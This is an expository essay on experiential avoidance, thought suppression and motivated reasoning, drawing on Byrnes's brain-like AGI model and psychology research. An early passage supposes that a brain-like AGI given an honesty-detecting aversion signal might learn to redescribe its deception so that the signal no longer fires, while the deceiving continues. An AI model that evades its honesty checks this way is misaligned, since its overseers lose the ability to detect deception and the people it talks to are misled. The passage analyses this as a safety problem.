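# Experiential avoidance in people and in brain-like AI: escaping an aversive thought without changing the act

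## How a thought can be aversive to a brain-like agent

Psychologists use the term experiential avoidance for being unwilling to stay in contact with one's own painful thoughts, feelings or memories, and trying to change or escape them even when this does harm. Some of these thoughts are about a person's own conduct, and people can sometimes escape them without changing what they do.

Suppose a salesman explaining a loan leaves out a fee that falls due in the second year. Halfway through the pitch he thinks, "I am misleading this customer," and the thought makes him uneasy. He can end the unease by mentioning the fee, since the thought is then no longer true. Or he can carry on as before and come to think of what he is doing as "keeping it simple". He then feels better, but the customer still signs with the same false belief about the cost. This is redescription. He represents the same act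 under another concept, and whatever in him reacted to the old concept reacts less to the new one.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and chooses by the same broad principles as the human brain. Suppose its designers want it to be honest and give it an aversion detector, a mechanism that responds to thoughts such as "I am deceiving her" with a negative signal. Deception here means acting to cause or preserve a false belief in someone else because the belief serves one's ends, even if one doesn't think of the act as deception. By this definition, the salesman is still deceiving his customer after he relabels what he is doing. The detector might teach the machine to stop deceiving, or it might teach it to stop thinking of its acts as deception. Which one happens depends on how a thought,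 as distinct from an act, becomes aversive.

### Thoughts, assessors and valence

In Byrnes's account, an agent's Thought Generator, located roughly in the cortex, builds thoughts from a world-model, which consists of the agent's learned concepts and predictions about its surroundings and itself. "Thought" here includes plans, memories and perceptions. As each thought forms, learned predictors called Thought Assessors each use it to estimate one signal, such as whether something sweet is about to reach the tongue or whether tears are coming. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of these predictors. Their estimates go to the Steering Subsystem, a mostly innate set of circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits can turn the estimates into a reaction even though they have no concept of a customer or a loan.

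One part of that reaction is valence, which Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, defines by what it does. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it stays, grows stronger and may set the arms moving. If it has negative valence, the brain drops it and looks for another, partly at random. Valence is different from how pleasant a thought feels. A cold person can find the idea of fetching a sweater motivating without enjoying the stairs. A thought can also have negative valence without being distressing, as when someone doing algebra considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it will not help and discards the idea. Byrnes mostly reserves the word "aversive" for thoughts that combine negative valence with bodily arousal.

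On this account, valence belongs to thoughts, not acts. Byrnes gives the example of a person with mixed feelings about going to the gym. Going is appealing when the person thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and unappealing when they think of it as spending an hour in a loud, cold, smelly room. Similarly, leaving out the fee has no valence of its own, but the thoughts "I am misleading her" and "I am keeping it simple" have different valences even though both are about the same omission.

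Byrnes adds that thoughts have parts, and that when one part counts in a thought's favour and another against it, the brain tries to throw out the bad part and keep the good. It can do this only to a limited extent, because the parts constrain one another. The salesman's thought contains a commission (good) and a misled customer (bad). Redescription amounts to dropping the second part while keeping the first, so the model can explain it without a special mechanism for self-deceit. We can't tell from the model alone whether brains do this often.

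Negative thoughts do not always go away. Anxious people ruminate, and people in pain cannot put the pain out of mind. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which he considers a separate mechanism that can hold a thought in place whatever its valence. A strong aversion might therefore leave the salesman stuck on the word "misleading".

The agent also learns in two ways. Its world-model learns from prediction errors. Someone who expects a ball to bounce, and sees it land with a thud, expects something else next time. Reward, a positive or negative signal inside the agent, trains what it finds worth doing or thinking. Someone who drops the ball on their foot to see what happens, and finds that it hurts, will probably not do it again. Prediction errors keep some check on the salesman's beliefs, so he cannot simply wish the fee out of his world-model. But many thoughts are compatible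 with what he knows, and valence affects which of them he goes on thinking (desire steers attention in other ways too).

### The hot stove

Byrnes uses the example of a hot stove to explain how an aversion attaches to a thought and then spreads. When a child touches the stove, pain reaches the Steering Subsystem directly from the body and causes strongly negative valence, whatever the Thought Assessors had predicted. The child's active thought at that moment is something like "I am touching the hot stove". Credit assignment, the learning step that attaches the value of a reward to the thoughts active just before it, then adjusts the Thought Assessors so that this thought is aversive even without a burn.

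Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active gets the credit, so timing matters a great deal. If a stranger punches a man who is thinking about last night's television, the man's attention has to jump to the punch before the learning happens, or he will come to dread the programme.

The child's world-model includes the fact that wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely. Thinking "I want to touch the stove" therefore weakly activates "I am touching the stove", which is already aversive. Credit assignment can also carry the negative value back from the later thought to the earlier one, as it does when habits form. Either way, wanting to touch the stove becomes aversive too and wanting *not* to touch it becomes appealing, so the child now has preferences about its own preferences.

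Experiments on people give some independent support for this kind of spread. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which Augustson and Dougher taught volunteers to sort eight stimuli into two arbitrary groups, then paired one member of the first group with electric shock. Aversion spread along the connections the volunteers had learned. They then made more avoidance responses to other members of that group, which had never been paired with shock, than to the corresponding members of the other group. By the same logic, a salesman who firmly regards "keeping it simple" as a kind of misleading would get little relief from the phrase.

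A stove burns a child's hand whatever the child calls it. A child who decides to call it a warm shelf gets burned again, and the aversion attaches to the new name as well. If "I am misleading her" worked like "I am touching the stove", the salesman would come to dislike deceiving, and then to dislike wanting to deceive. But if he describes the deception another way, nothing corrects him unless the customer finds out. In a machine whose aversion detector reads its thoughts, the negative signal itself depends on the concept in use, so an act the machine classes under another concept may produce no signal to learn from.

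### How much of this is established

Byrnes's model is a hypothesis about the brain, which he presents as his own belief and not as a consensus. Some of its parts are standard. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Researchers also widely use "actor-critic" models, in which a critic learns how good each situation is and an actor learns which response to choose. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* lists the dopamine system, the striatum and the prefrontal cortex among the brain structures to which researchers have applied these models. Byrnes grants that even his claim that the brain does model-based reinforcement learning is somewhat controversial, but he means only that people predict, use their predictions to choose, and learn from what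 hurts.

Other parts are his own synthesis. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to a Learning Subsystem that starts from scratch, and most of the innate work to the rest. He also proposes the Thought Assessors, their location (largely in the striatum and nearby structures), and a single valence signal that keeps or discards any thought. A researcher who plainly likes the theory, and who had earlier proposed a related idea about the brain's training signals, reviewed it in the magazine Asterisk. The researcher concluded that neuroscience supports the outline but that the theory is "far from validated in its details". Testing it properly might take very large brain-mapping projects.

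The same essay in Asterisk cites songbirds as evidence that reward can depend on something internal. When a young bird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to a remembered song, and these error signals fade when it sings to a mate. This is good evidence that a brain can compute reward against an internal standard and change the computation with the setting. But the bird is still judging a sound it has made, so the finding doesn't show that a reward signal can respond to a thought alone.

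### Why avoidance lasts

Negative reinforcement occurs when a response ends or prevents something unpleasant and so becomes more likely next time. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, describes an old puzzle about responses that prevent something. Aversive events are absent most of the time (a rat, for example, spends nearly all its life not receiving shocks), so how could their absence reinforce anything?

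Orval Mowrer's answer, as Krypotos and colleagues recount it, was the two-factor theory. An animal first learns by Pavlovian association to fear a tone that comes before a shock. Any response that then turns off the tone, or gets the animal away from it, reduces the fear, and that reduction reinforces the response. Mowrer regarded the missing shock as only a by-product. For the salesman, the sentence in his head is like the tone, and changing the sentence is like turning the tone off. Under the theory, the drop in fear can reinforce that change even if he does nothing about the customer.

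Later data went against Mowrer's view of the role of fear. Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded, then played the buzzer repeatedly without shock. This procedure usually extinguishes fear, but the dogs kept jumping for a long time. Seligman and Johnston proposed that the dog expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, and because it always jumps, it never learns that staying has become safe. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that avoidance has several reinforcers, including early fear reduction, the absence of the expected harm, and safety signals, which are cues that accompany that absence. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) extends the finding on safety signals from animals to people. A soothing phrase might serve as such a signal, though that is speculation.

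A reinforcement-learning account shows how avoidance can persist after the danger has gone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an animal that passes through six states in a box, starting with a light and ending about ten seconds later in a shock. It can jump a barrier to safety, for a small penalty. Repeated shocks spread negative value from state 6 back to the earlier states, and the animal learns to jump as soon as the light comes on. State 1 then becomes much less negative because it now leads to safety, so a practised avoider can be quite calm. If the experimenters then switch off the shock, the animal still hardly ever enters states 2 to 6, so their negative values hardly change.

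In one experiment with rodents, the barrier became passable just as the shocks ended. The animals still jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials and kept jumping for many more. It took 270 trials before they stayed in the old compartment past the time when the shock used to come. When the modellers removed their simulated agent's ability to jump, it had to walk through to state 6, where it met no shock, and the avoidance weakened. Therapists do something similar in exposure with response prevention, where a patient enters the feared situation and refrains from the usual protective behaviour. The agent's negative values only had to fall far enough for it to start learning from experience again.

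Moutoussis and colleagues also show what avoidance cannot do. Let *p* be a person's belief that a situation is benign, and *q* the probability that a harmful situation would happen to do no harm this time. After one harmless encounter, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

p / (p + q(1 − p)),

which is greater than *p* whenever *q* is below 1 and *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.5, for example, it rises to about 0.33. Nobody avoids perfectly, so the occasional lapse should wear the fear away, if slowly. Avoidance can therefore delay the correction of a false fear, but it cannot make the fear grow, as fears often do when a disorder develops. For growth the authors need a further mechanism. They suggest that anxious people treat harmless outcomes as near misses and stop giving the benign explanation its due.

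The human evidence that avoidance persists is reasonable but not uniform. In several of the virtual-reality experiments in *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity*, volunteers still kept some distance from a cue that no longer led to anything unpleasant, even though they had been told to approach it. Healthy volunteers in *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* kept avoiding even when an unexpected pain had made the choice less predictable. However, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* indicates that past avoidance need not by itself impair later learning. It is even less clear why costly avoidance persists in patients. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* suggests that their relief doesn't fade with repetition and that avoidance becomes a habit, but describes this as speculative.

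These experiments measured jumps, key presses and distances. Moutoussis and colleagues count mental acts among an agent's actions, so the same learning could in principle apply to a switch of thought, but that goes beyond the evidence. If it does apply, the salesman should switch earlier with practice, as the rat comes to jump at the first light, until he changes the subject in his head whenever the fee comes to mind. The rat takes many trials to learn that the box is now safe, because it finds out only when it happens to jump late and no shock comes, whereas the salesman's thought was correct all along. He doesn't learn that he could have kept thinking about the fee long enough to mention it, and that this would also have ended his unease.

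## Experiential avoidance: definition, measurement and evidence

*Experiential Avoidance and Behavioral Disorders* (Hayes, Wilson and colleagues, 1996) defines experiential avoidance as being unwilling to stay in contact with a private experience and taking steps to change its form, its frequency or the situations that bring it on. Private experiences here are bodily sensations, emotions, thoughts, memories and inclinations to act. The term covers both keeping a thought away and escaping one that has already arrived.

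The salesman who leaves out the fee can satisfy this definition in two ways. He can think about the fee less often, which changes the frequency of the thought, or he can keep thinking about the omission but call it "keeping it simple", which changes its form. Hayes and colleagues would probably accept the second case as readily as the first, because the coping strategies they count as experiential avoidance include looking on the bright side and telling oneself things to feel better. But nearly all the experiments are about frequency.

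The definition does not mention harm. Hayes and colleagues say that there is often nothing wrong with relaxing, putting off a distracting thought or avoiding physical pain. They limit their argument to avoidance that persists even when it does harm, fails to help or distorts a person's life, and they call only this kind pathological.

### What the avoiding is for

Psychiatric manuals group disorders by their signs and symptoms. Hayes and colleagues wanted to group behaviour by the process that produces it and keeps it going, which they call functional classification. Their example is headaches, which can come from influenza, bad eyesight or a ruptured blood vessel and need different treatment in each case. One process can also produce very different behaviour. One person drinks to dull anxiety and another hides at home for the same reason. So we can't identify avoidance from a list of acts,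 and have to find out what each act is for.

A dental patient who listens to a podcast so as not to notice the drilling is engaging in experiential avoidance, but one who listens to podcasts all day and simply hasn't taken her headphones off is not. The podcast does no harm in either case, because the dentist fixes the tooth whether or not she pays attention. But how she avoids noticing the drilling may matter. Hayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cioffi and Holloway caused volunteers pain with cold and told them to think about their room at home, concentrate on the sensations in their hand, or eliminate all thoughts of pain. Discomfort faded fastest in those who concentrated on the hand and slowest in those who tried to eliminate the thoughts. Later in the hour, the group that tried to eliminate the thoughts also rated a harmless vibration as more unpleasant than the others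 did. So listening to a podcast is probably better than trying not to think about the drill.

Drinking to forget is by definition experiential avoidance, but not all drinking is. In a study by Sanchez-Craig, 70 people described 297 occasions on which they drank, and on nearly 80% of them they were trying to change how they felt. On some of those occasions they wanted more pleasure, which is avoidance only if the absence of pleasure counts as something to escape. Hayes and colleagues argue roughly this about stimulants and boredom, but it stretches the concept rather far. A man who drinks to forget a quarrel with his brother avoids the memory for an evening, but the two are still not speaking the next morning.

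The third case is a bank statement that someone leaves unopened on the kitchen table. If she has already checked her balance on her phone, she has no need to open it. But if she suspects that she is overdrawn and leaves the envelope shut because she doesn't want to see the figure, she has altered a situation that would bring on a painful thought, while the overdraft charges keep mounting. Unlike the dental patient, she is avoiding information that she could act on. Hayes and colleagues consider this a major way in which experiential avoidance does damage, because people put their effort into managing the feeling and don't make the necessary change. The salesman does the same, but the harm falls on his customer.

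### How it differs from its neighbours

Staying off a street because of muggers is ordinary avoidance of a situation. To an observer, people with agoraphobia behave the same way, but according to Hayes and colleagues they fear their own reaction to the place.

Hayes and colleagues think that language gives humans much more to avoid than other animals have. They imagine a rat that has learned to press one lever for food if it has just had a shock and another if it has not. The rat can in a sense report the shock, and doing so is not unpleasant because it leads to food. But a person who describes a trauma may feel the pain again. On Hayes and colleagues' theory, words take on some of the psychological effects of what they refer to. The influence also runs the other way, so describing one's behaviour differently can change how one responds to it. This theory comes from one school of behavioural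 psychology, and others would explain the contrast differently. If the theory is right, the word "misleading" can hurt the salesman even when nobody else hears it, and replacing the word can bring him relief.

Thought suppression is narrower than experiential avoidance. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, defines it as a deliberate attempt to get unwanted content out of consciousness, or to stop it entering when it is likely to intrude. Leaving the envelope shut is therefore experiential avoidance but not suppression. Opening it and then trying to think about something else would be both.

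Emotion regulation is broader than experiential avoidance, since it includes working up anger before a match or calming a child. A nervous speaker who breathes slowly and then gives the talk, still a bit nervous, has regulated an emotion while remaining willing to feel it. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (2024), an article on treating traumatic memories, raises the question of whether "letting go of thoughts" in mindfulness practice is a way of suppressing them.

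### Measuring it

Researchers mostly measure experiential avoidance by asking people about themselves. *Measuring experiential avoidance* (Hayes, Strosahl and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Acceptance and Action Questionnaire (AAQ), in which people rate nine statements from 1 (never true) to 7 (always true). In a sample of patients, a single factor explained how answers to the nine statements varied together, and a second sample of patients confirmed this. Including eight further samples, more than 2,400 people took part. Those with higher scores had more depression, anxiety, specific fears and trauma, and a lower quality of life. Scores also correlated with self-deceptive positivity, roughly a sincere but inflated view of oneself.

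The AAQ's nine items were not especially consistent with one another. Psychologists usually measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect. *The Use of Structured Imagery and Dispositional Measurement*, a study of mindfulness skills, reports an alpha of 0.70 for the AAQ, and 0.65 in its own sample. The seven-item revision, the AAQ-II, was more consistent, with alphas from 0.78 to 0.88 across six samples, according to *Dealing With the Pandemic of COVID-19 in Portugal*.

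The seven items of the AAQ-II may measure distress as well as avoidance. One item is "I am afraid of my feelings", and another is "Emotions cause problems in my life". A depressed woman who never avoids a feeling could truthfully agree with the second. Allen (2021), in *An exploration of the relationships of experiential avoidance*, concludes from earlier work that the AAQ-II appears to measure negative affect, psychological distress and some aspects of avoidant coping. *The Brief Experiential Avoidance Questionnaire*, which reports the validation of a French scale, cites several studies in which AAQ-II scores correlated more strongly with negative affect and neuroticism (a lasting tendency to feel bad) than with other measures of avoidance or acceptance. A scale of avoidance should show the opposite pattern. If the critics are right, the AAQ-II correlates with depression largely because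 it measures distress.

The theory predicts some overlap between the questionnaire and measures of distress, because if avoidance makes people miserable, avoiders should score high on misery. But this does not explain why the scale agrees better with neuroticism than with other scales of avoidance. Hayes and colleagues reported in 2004 that other measures of avoidant coping, and self-deceptive positivity, could not fully account for the link between the AAQ and psychopathology. That result was for the original version, and it concerned a different criticism, that the AAQ added nothing to existing measures of avoidance.

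Another reply is that the AAQ-II now measures psychological flexibility, the ability to persist with or change a course of action in line with one's values even when unpleasant thoughts and feelings are present. Experiential avoidance is only one of six processes that are supposed to reduce this flexibility, so we shouldn't expect a close match with scales of avoidance alone. But a measure of something broader cannot settle claims about avoidance in particular. A later version, the AAQ-3, changes the wording. *Measurement of psychological inflexibility*, which compares the two versions, sets the old item about emotions causing problems beside a new one, "How I react to emotions causes problems in important areas of my life". The new item is at least about what people do about their emotions, though an unhappy person might still struggle to answer the two differently.

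Gámez and colleagues wrote a longer instrument, the Multidimensional Experiential Avoidance Questionnaire (MEAQ), whose 62 items cover six dimensions. *Functional Coping Dynamics and Experiential Avoidance in a Community Sample* gives example items for two of them. One, for procrastination, is "I try to put off unpleasant tasks for as long as possible", and the woman with the bank statement would probably agree with it. The other, for distraction and suppression, is "When something upsetting comes up, I try very hard to stop thinking about it". The remaining dimensions are avoiding uncomfortable situations, finding distress unacceptable, repression or denial, and distress endurance, which is scored in reverse.

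There is better evidence that the MEAQ measures something other than distress. *Using Genetic Algorithms in a Large Nationally Representative American Sample*, a paper on shortening the MEAQ, reports that Gámez and colleagues found the six subscales related differently to other psychological measures even after controlling for negative emotionality. *Psychometric properties of the chinese version of multidimensional experiential avoidance questionnaire-30* tested a 30-item version on samples of 546 and 511 people. The answers fitted the same six factors, and scores still predicted depression, anxiety and stress after controlling for both neuroticism and the AAQ-II. Both results suggest that avoidance is worth measuring separately from distress, and that early studies using the AAQ-II may have measured it badly.

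All these questionnaires rely on people's reports of what they do with unwelcome thoughts, so they may miss avoidance in someone like the salesman. A person who has thoroughly relabelled his conduct may not know that he had an unwelcome thought, and so might score quite low.

### White bears

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter decides who suppresses what. In the best-known one, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came to mind, and then gave each student two five-minute tasks. In one task, students tried not to think of a white bear, but rang a bell whenever it came to mind. In the other, they tried to think of it. Half the students did the suppression task first, and half did it second.

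The students thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. The study became famous for finding that students who had first suppressed the thought, and were then allowed to think it, rang the bell or mentioned the bear about 22 times in five minutes. Those who had thought about it from the outset did so about 16 times. The first group also rang the bell more often as the five minutes went on, whereas ringing slowed down in every other period.

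In a second experiment the difference was larger, with 34.05 thoughts of the bear after suppression and 15.47 without suppression. A third group was told to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. They still thought of the bear during suppression, but afterwards they had only 21.00 thoughts of it, significantly fewer than the suppression group. Wegner and colleagues explained that people trying to distract themselves look at the light switch, then the table, then the door, and link each in memory to the bear as something that is not the bear, so the whole room later reminds them of it. In their account, someone who thinks only of a Volkswagen forms fewer such links.

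Wegner later proposed the theory of ironic processes, which divides suppression into an effortful search for other things to think about and an automatic monitor that checks for the unwanted thought. If something else takes up the person's attention, the search falters but the monitor keeps working, so the thought should come more often even while the person is trying to suppress it.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) tested both predictions in a meta-analysis of 31 studies. It reports each result as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where a positive value means the suppressors had more of the unwanted thought. After suppression the average *d* was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35), a small rebound. But small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and when Wang and colleagues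 corrected for this, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero. They warn that the correction is imprecise when studies differ as much as these do. Niczyporuk adds that in 46% of the cases in their analysis, the suppressors afterwards had numerically less of the unwanted thought than the comparison group.

During suppression, people with nothing else to do thought of the target far less than the comparison group (*d* = −1.38), but this is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues only included studies where the comparison group was trying to concentrate on the target. When the suppressors also had to remember a string of digits, work against the clock or put up with pain, the effect reversed (*d* = 0.34), and they had *more* of the unwanted thought than people who were trying to have it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reversal depends partly on the measure,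 because the studies that found it used tasks that show how readily a thought comes to mind instead of asking people what they had been thinking. With that caution, the finding suggests that trying to suppress a thought while busy, as the salesman does during his pitch, can backfire.

### Training people to suppress their fears

Another line of experiments has given nearly opposite results. In the think/no-think task, volunteers learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. On a later test, they remember these second words less well than words they had not tried to suppress. Niczyporuk judges that this effect replicates well in healthy people.

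Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, applied the method to people's own fears. They trained 120 adults from 16 countries by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person listed 20 feared events that could realistically happen within two years, along with hopes and neutral events, and gave each a cue word. In training, a cue appeared for four seconds. The person had to recognise the event, keep attending to the cue, and block any further thought or image. They did this 36 times for each event over three days. Sixty-one people suppressed fears, and 59 suppressed neutral events as a comparison group.

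The fears did not rebound. Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of the suppressed events and found them less vivid than matched events they had not suppressed. Only one person of 120 recalled more details of the suppressed events than before. Six of the 61 who suppressed fears found them more vivid afterwards, but five of the 61 said the same of fears they had not suppressed. Three months later, the difference between suppressed and unsuppressed events had disappeared, and both memory and vividness were still below their starting level.

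Mental health also improved. On a combined index of six measures, including depression, worry and well-being, people who had suppressed fears gained more than those who had suppressed neutral events, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Imagining happy events helped no more than imagining neutral ones. After three months the fear group was still less depressed than before training, but the two groups no longer differed on the combined index. The lasting gains were mostly in people who had started with high anxiety or post-traumatic stress, the opposite of what clinicians had feared. Some of these subgroups were very small (11 people with probable post-traumatic stress disorder), and the measures were self-reports. The comparison group had also trained in suppression and met the experimenter just as often, so attention and expectation alone cannot easily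 explain the immediate difference.

Mamat and Anderson think the two tasks give different results because trying not to think of a white bear means keeping the bear in mind as the thing to watch for. Their own participants only had to stop a reminder from leading to the thought. Mamat and Anderson believe their task is closer to how people suppress thoughts in daily life, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

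### Does avoiding a thought backfire?

The evidence is now against the claim that suppressed thoughts generally come back stronger. The rebound is small at best, and training people to suppress real fears did not produce it. The weaker claim that suppression tends to fail when a person is distracted still holds up.

But Hayes and colleagues also claimed that avoidance stops people from doing what they need to do, and none of these experiments tested that. Thoughts of a white bear don't call for any action, and Mamat and Anderson did not measure whether their participants went on to deal with the things they feared. Their participants also faced the reminder each time and acknowledged what it stood for before blocking the rest, which the woman with the bank statement does not do. Forgetting the envelope completely would not make her problem smaller. It might well make it larger, because she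 would lose the occasional pang of worry that could still make her open it. Similarly, if suppression reliably backfired, the salesman's bad conscience would keep returning and he might eventually mention the fee. The better suppression works, the less likely he is to tell the customer.

Mamat and Anderson studied fear rather than guilt. Immediately after training, their participants found the suppressed fears less vivid and less distressing. Guilt might respond in the same way, which would give a person relief without any change in conduct, but that is a guess.

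### Cause and correlation

Questionnaire studies have established that avoidance and psychological trouble go together, but it is much less clear which causes which. People who say they are always trying to put problems out of mind tend to be more depressed, but this may be because they have more upsetting thoughts to put out of mind. Mamat and Anderson note that people with anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress are also less successful at suppressing thoughts in the laboratory, so they might try more often because it works less well for them.

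In a few studies, avoidance came before the disorders it might cause. Hayes and colleagues cite work by Craske and others on people with agoraphobia. Extensive avoiders went on to develop more additional anxiety disorders than minimal avoiders did, though the two groups had not differed before their first panic attack. Numbness and avoidance of reminders soon after a trauma were also far more common in people who later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. These findings fit the idea that avoidance does harm, but perhaps the worst affected people simply avoid the most. In another study, Craske and colleagues told some clients to distract themselves during treatment and others to focus on the sensations they feared. The distracted clients were doing better when treatment ended, but the others were doing better six months later. This comes closer to showing that avoidance causes harm, though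 only for one disorder and one kind of distraction.

Chawla and Ostafin (2007) reviewed the empirical work in *Experiential avoidance as a functional dimensional approach to psychopathology* and concluded only that experiential avoidance "may be implicated" in various disorders. They mainly criticized researchers for defining and measuring it inconsistently, and they asked for evidence that it predicts anything beyond what related concepts predict. Later work on the MEAQ partly provides that evidence, but such surveys cannot show cause. Niczyporuk, who reviewed suppression in particular, concludes that healthy people can suppress thoughts effectively, that nobody has convincingly shown that doing so backfires, and that whether it is good for them depends on the person and the situation.

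## How wanting something to be true changes what a person thinks about

People who push an unwelcome thought out of mind may still believe it. A woman who leaves her bank statement unopened would probably admit she is overdrawn if a friend asked. But wishes can also change what people believe. Suppose she goes over the month in her head, remembers a refund she is owed, forgets the car repair, and concludes that she is just about in credit. This is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants influences how they reason.

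Wishful thinking is believing something because one would like it to be true, and it needn't involve any reasoning. Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not the belief is welcome. A football fan might want his team to win but expect it to lose. He shows confirmation bias if he makes too much of a report that the striker is injured because it fits his expectation, and motivated reasoning if he seizes on a rumour that the striker has recovered. Most people's wishes and expectations agree most of the time, which has made confirmation bias and motivated reasoning hard to tell apart in experiments.

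### Building a case

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a seemingly reasonable case for it, one that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who wants to believe that she will do well searches her memory and finds more successes than failures. She may also work out a theory of why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. She doesn't notice that if she had wanted to believe something else, she would have recalled different memories and perhaps made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

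Several experiments show that wanting something to be true influences what people believe, but only within limits. In one, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some extraverts and introverts to believe that extraversion was beneficial, and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had heard praised. But whichever trait that was, the extraverts still considered themselves much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted, and slower to recall times when they had been extraverted.

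Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment shows a similar limit. The experimenters induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable, intriguing and exciting. Afterwards these people rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a usual rating of about −0.45. They had talked themselves into finding it mildly pleasant, but not exciting.

If Kunda is right, people should do less of this when they know little that could support the conclusion they want. She cites a study in which men who expected to go on a date with a woman found her no more likable than men who expected only a brief meeting, although in earlier studies the prospect of a date had made people more favourable. Kunda suggests that these men had nothing from which to build a good impression, because they knew only trivial things about the woman, such as which foods and colours she preferred. Vague concepts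 make it easier to reach the desired conclusion. Dunning and colleagues found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clearly defined ones, and that the tendency shrinks when the experimenter supplies a definition. Similarly, the salesman can more easily find a sense of "misleading" that doesn't cover what he did than persuade himself that the loan has no fee in the second year.

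Kunda's idea that the bias lies in what people retrieve from memory has held up less well than the general effect. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the later work, including a meta-analysis which found that people remember information better when they like it, though the difference was small and varied a lot between studies. The difference is also hard to interpret, because someone may remember an awkward fact about a favourite politician in order to have an answer to it. The clearest evidence is for bias in how people judge information they are given. They look harder for faults in a study when they dislike its result.

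Wanting to be accurate reduces bias to some extent. People who expect to justify their judgements to others consider more alternatives and rely less on stereotypes, though in Tetlock's experiments this worked only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. Kunda suspected that when someone also wants a particular answer, a stronger wish to be right might make the bias worse, because they would work harder to justify that answer. Nobody had tested this properly when she wrote. Hutmacher and colleagues report that incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning somewhat, while findings are mixed on whether people who reason well are less prone to it or just better at defending what they already think.

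### Why an empty wallet looks empty

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes argues that people can't believe whatever they want because the world-model learns from prediction errors. One look inside an empty wallet corrects the belief that it is full of cash, however disappointing that is. Without this correction, people might spend all day opening their wallets, expecting each time to find them stuffed with cash.

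However, reward trains what people do and what they attend to, and this determines what the world-model learns from. Byrnes imagines wanting to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't make himself believe it by willpower, but he can search the internet for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world-model would then learn from these stories just as it learns from an empty wallet, and he would end up with a strong and sincere belief. His mistake would be in choosing what to read, rather than in how he responded to any one story.

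This also explains why people stay away from good arguments against their views. Someone who has held a belief for years knows from experience that if he reads a book with a strong objection and tries to understand it, he may start to have doubts. He might then lose the respect of his friends or have to rethink a whole subject. Since people plan ahead, the prospect of unpleasant doubt makes the book unappealing before he opens it. He may wish that he wanted to read it, and still not read it. Byrnes treats confirmation bias as part of the same process, because he assumes that doubting a belief is itself often unwelcome. That assumption fails for the gloomy fan, who would love to be wrong, so Byrnes would need another explanation of why the fan makes so much of the injury.

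Byrnes and Kunda explain the limit on wishful thinking differently. In Kunda's account, people try to be rational and give up a conclusion they can't justify. Byrnes thinks the world-model corrects itself whether or not people care about being rational. Byrnes's explanation works best when people can make new observations that could contradict them, but many of Kunda's volunteers were searching their memories. To cover those cases, Byrnes must also assume that a thought seems plausible only if it fits the rest of the world-model. He assumes this about plans, and an extravert's memories of parties would presumably make "I am an introvert" a poor fit in the same way.

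Hutmacher and colleagues describe a proposal by Sommer and others that is close to Byrnes's account. According to this proposal, wishes affect which evidence people select and how they process it, but not the last step, in which the belief changes in response to that evidence. Other researchers believe that this last step is biased too, and that people adjust their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Critics reply that the apparent asymmetry may be a statistical artefact of the experiments' design. The dispute is unresolved, and Byrnes's account depends partly on the outcome.

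### Looking for faults in one's own design

Desire also affects how long people go on thinking. In Byrnes's first example, he wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. He keeps the ending of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", while he tries one beginning after another, until he finds one that makes a believable story. The valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts, so the appealing ending makes even his half-formed ideas more appealing, and he keeps thinking.

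Suppose an engineer has designed a widget and sits down to work out how it might fail. She has to keep the ending "and then the widget fails" in mind while she tries out beginnings, such as the hinge cracking in the cold. That ending is unpleasant, because a flaw would be embarrassing and mean redoing a lot of work, and it makes every thought that includes it less appealing. If her curiosity about the hinge is worth +1 and the failed widget −5, the whole thought comes to −4, and her brain tends to drop a thought like that and move on to another. So she may never start the search, or she may stop at the slightest excuse, such as a new email.

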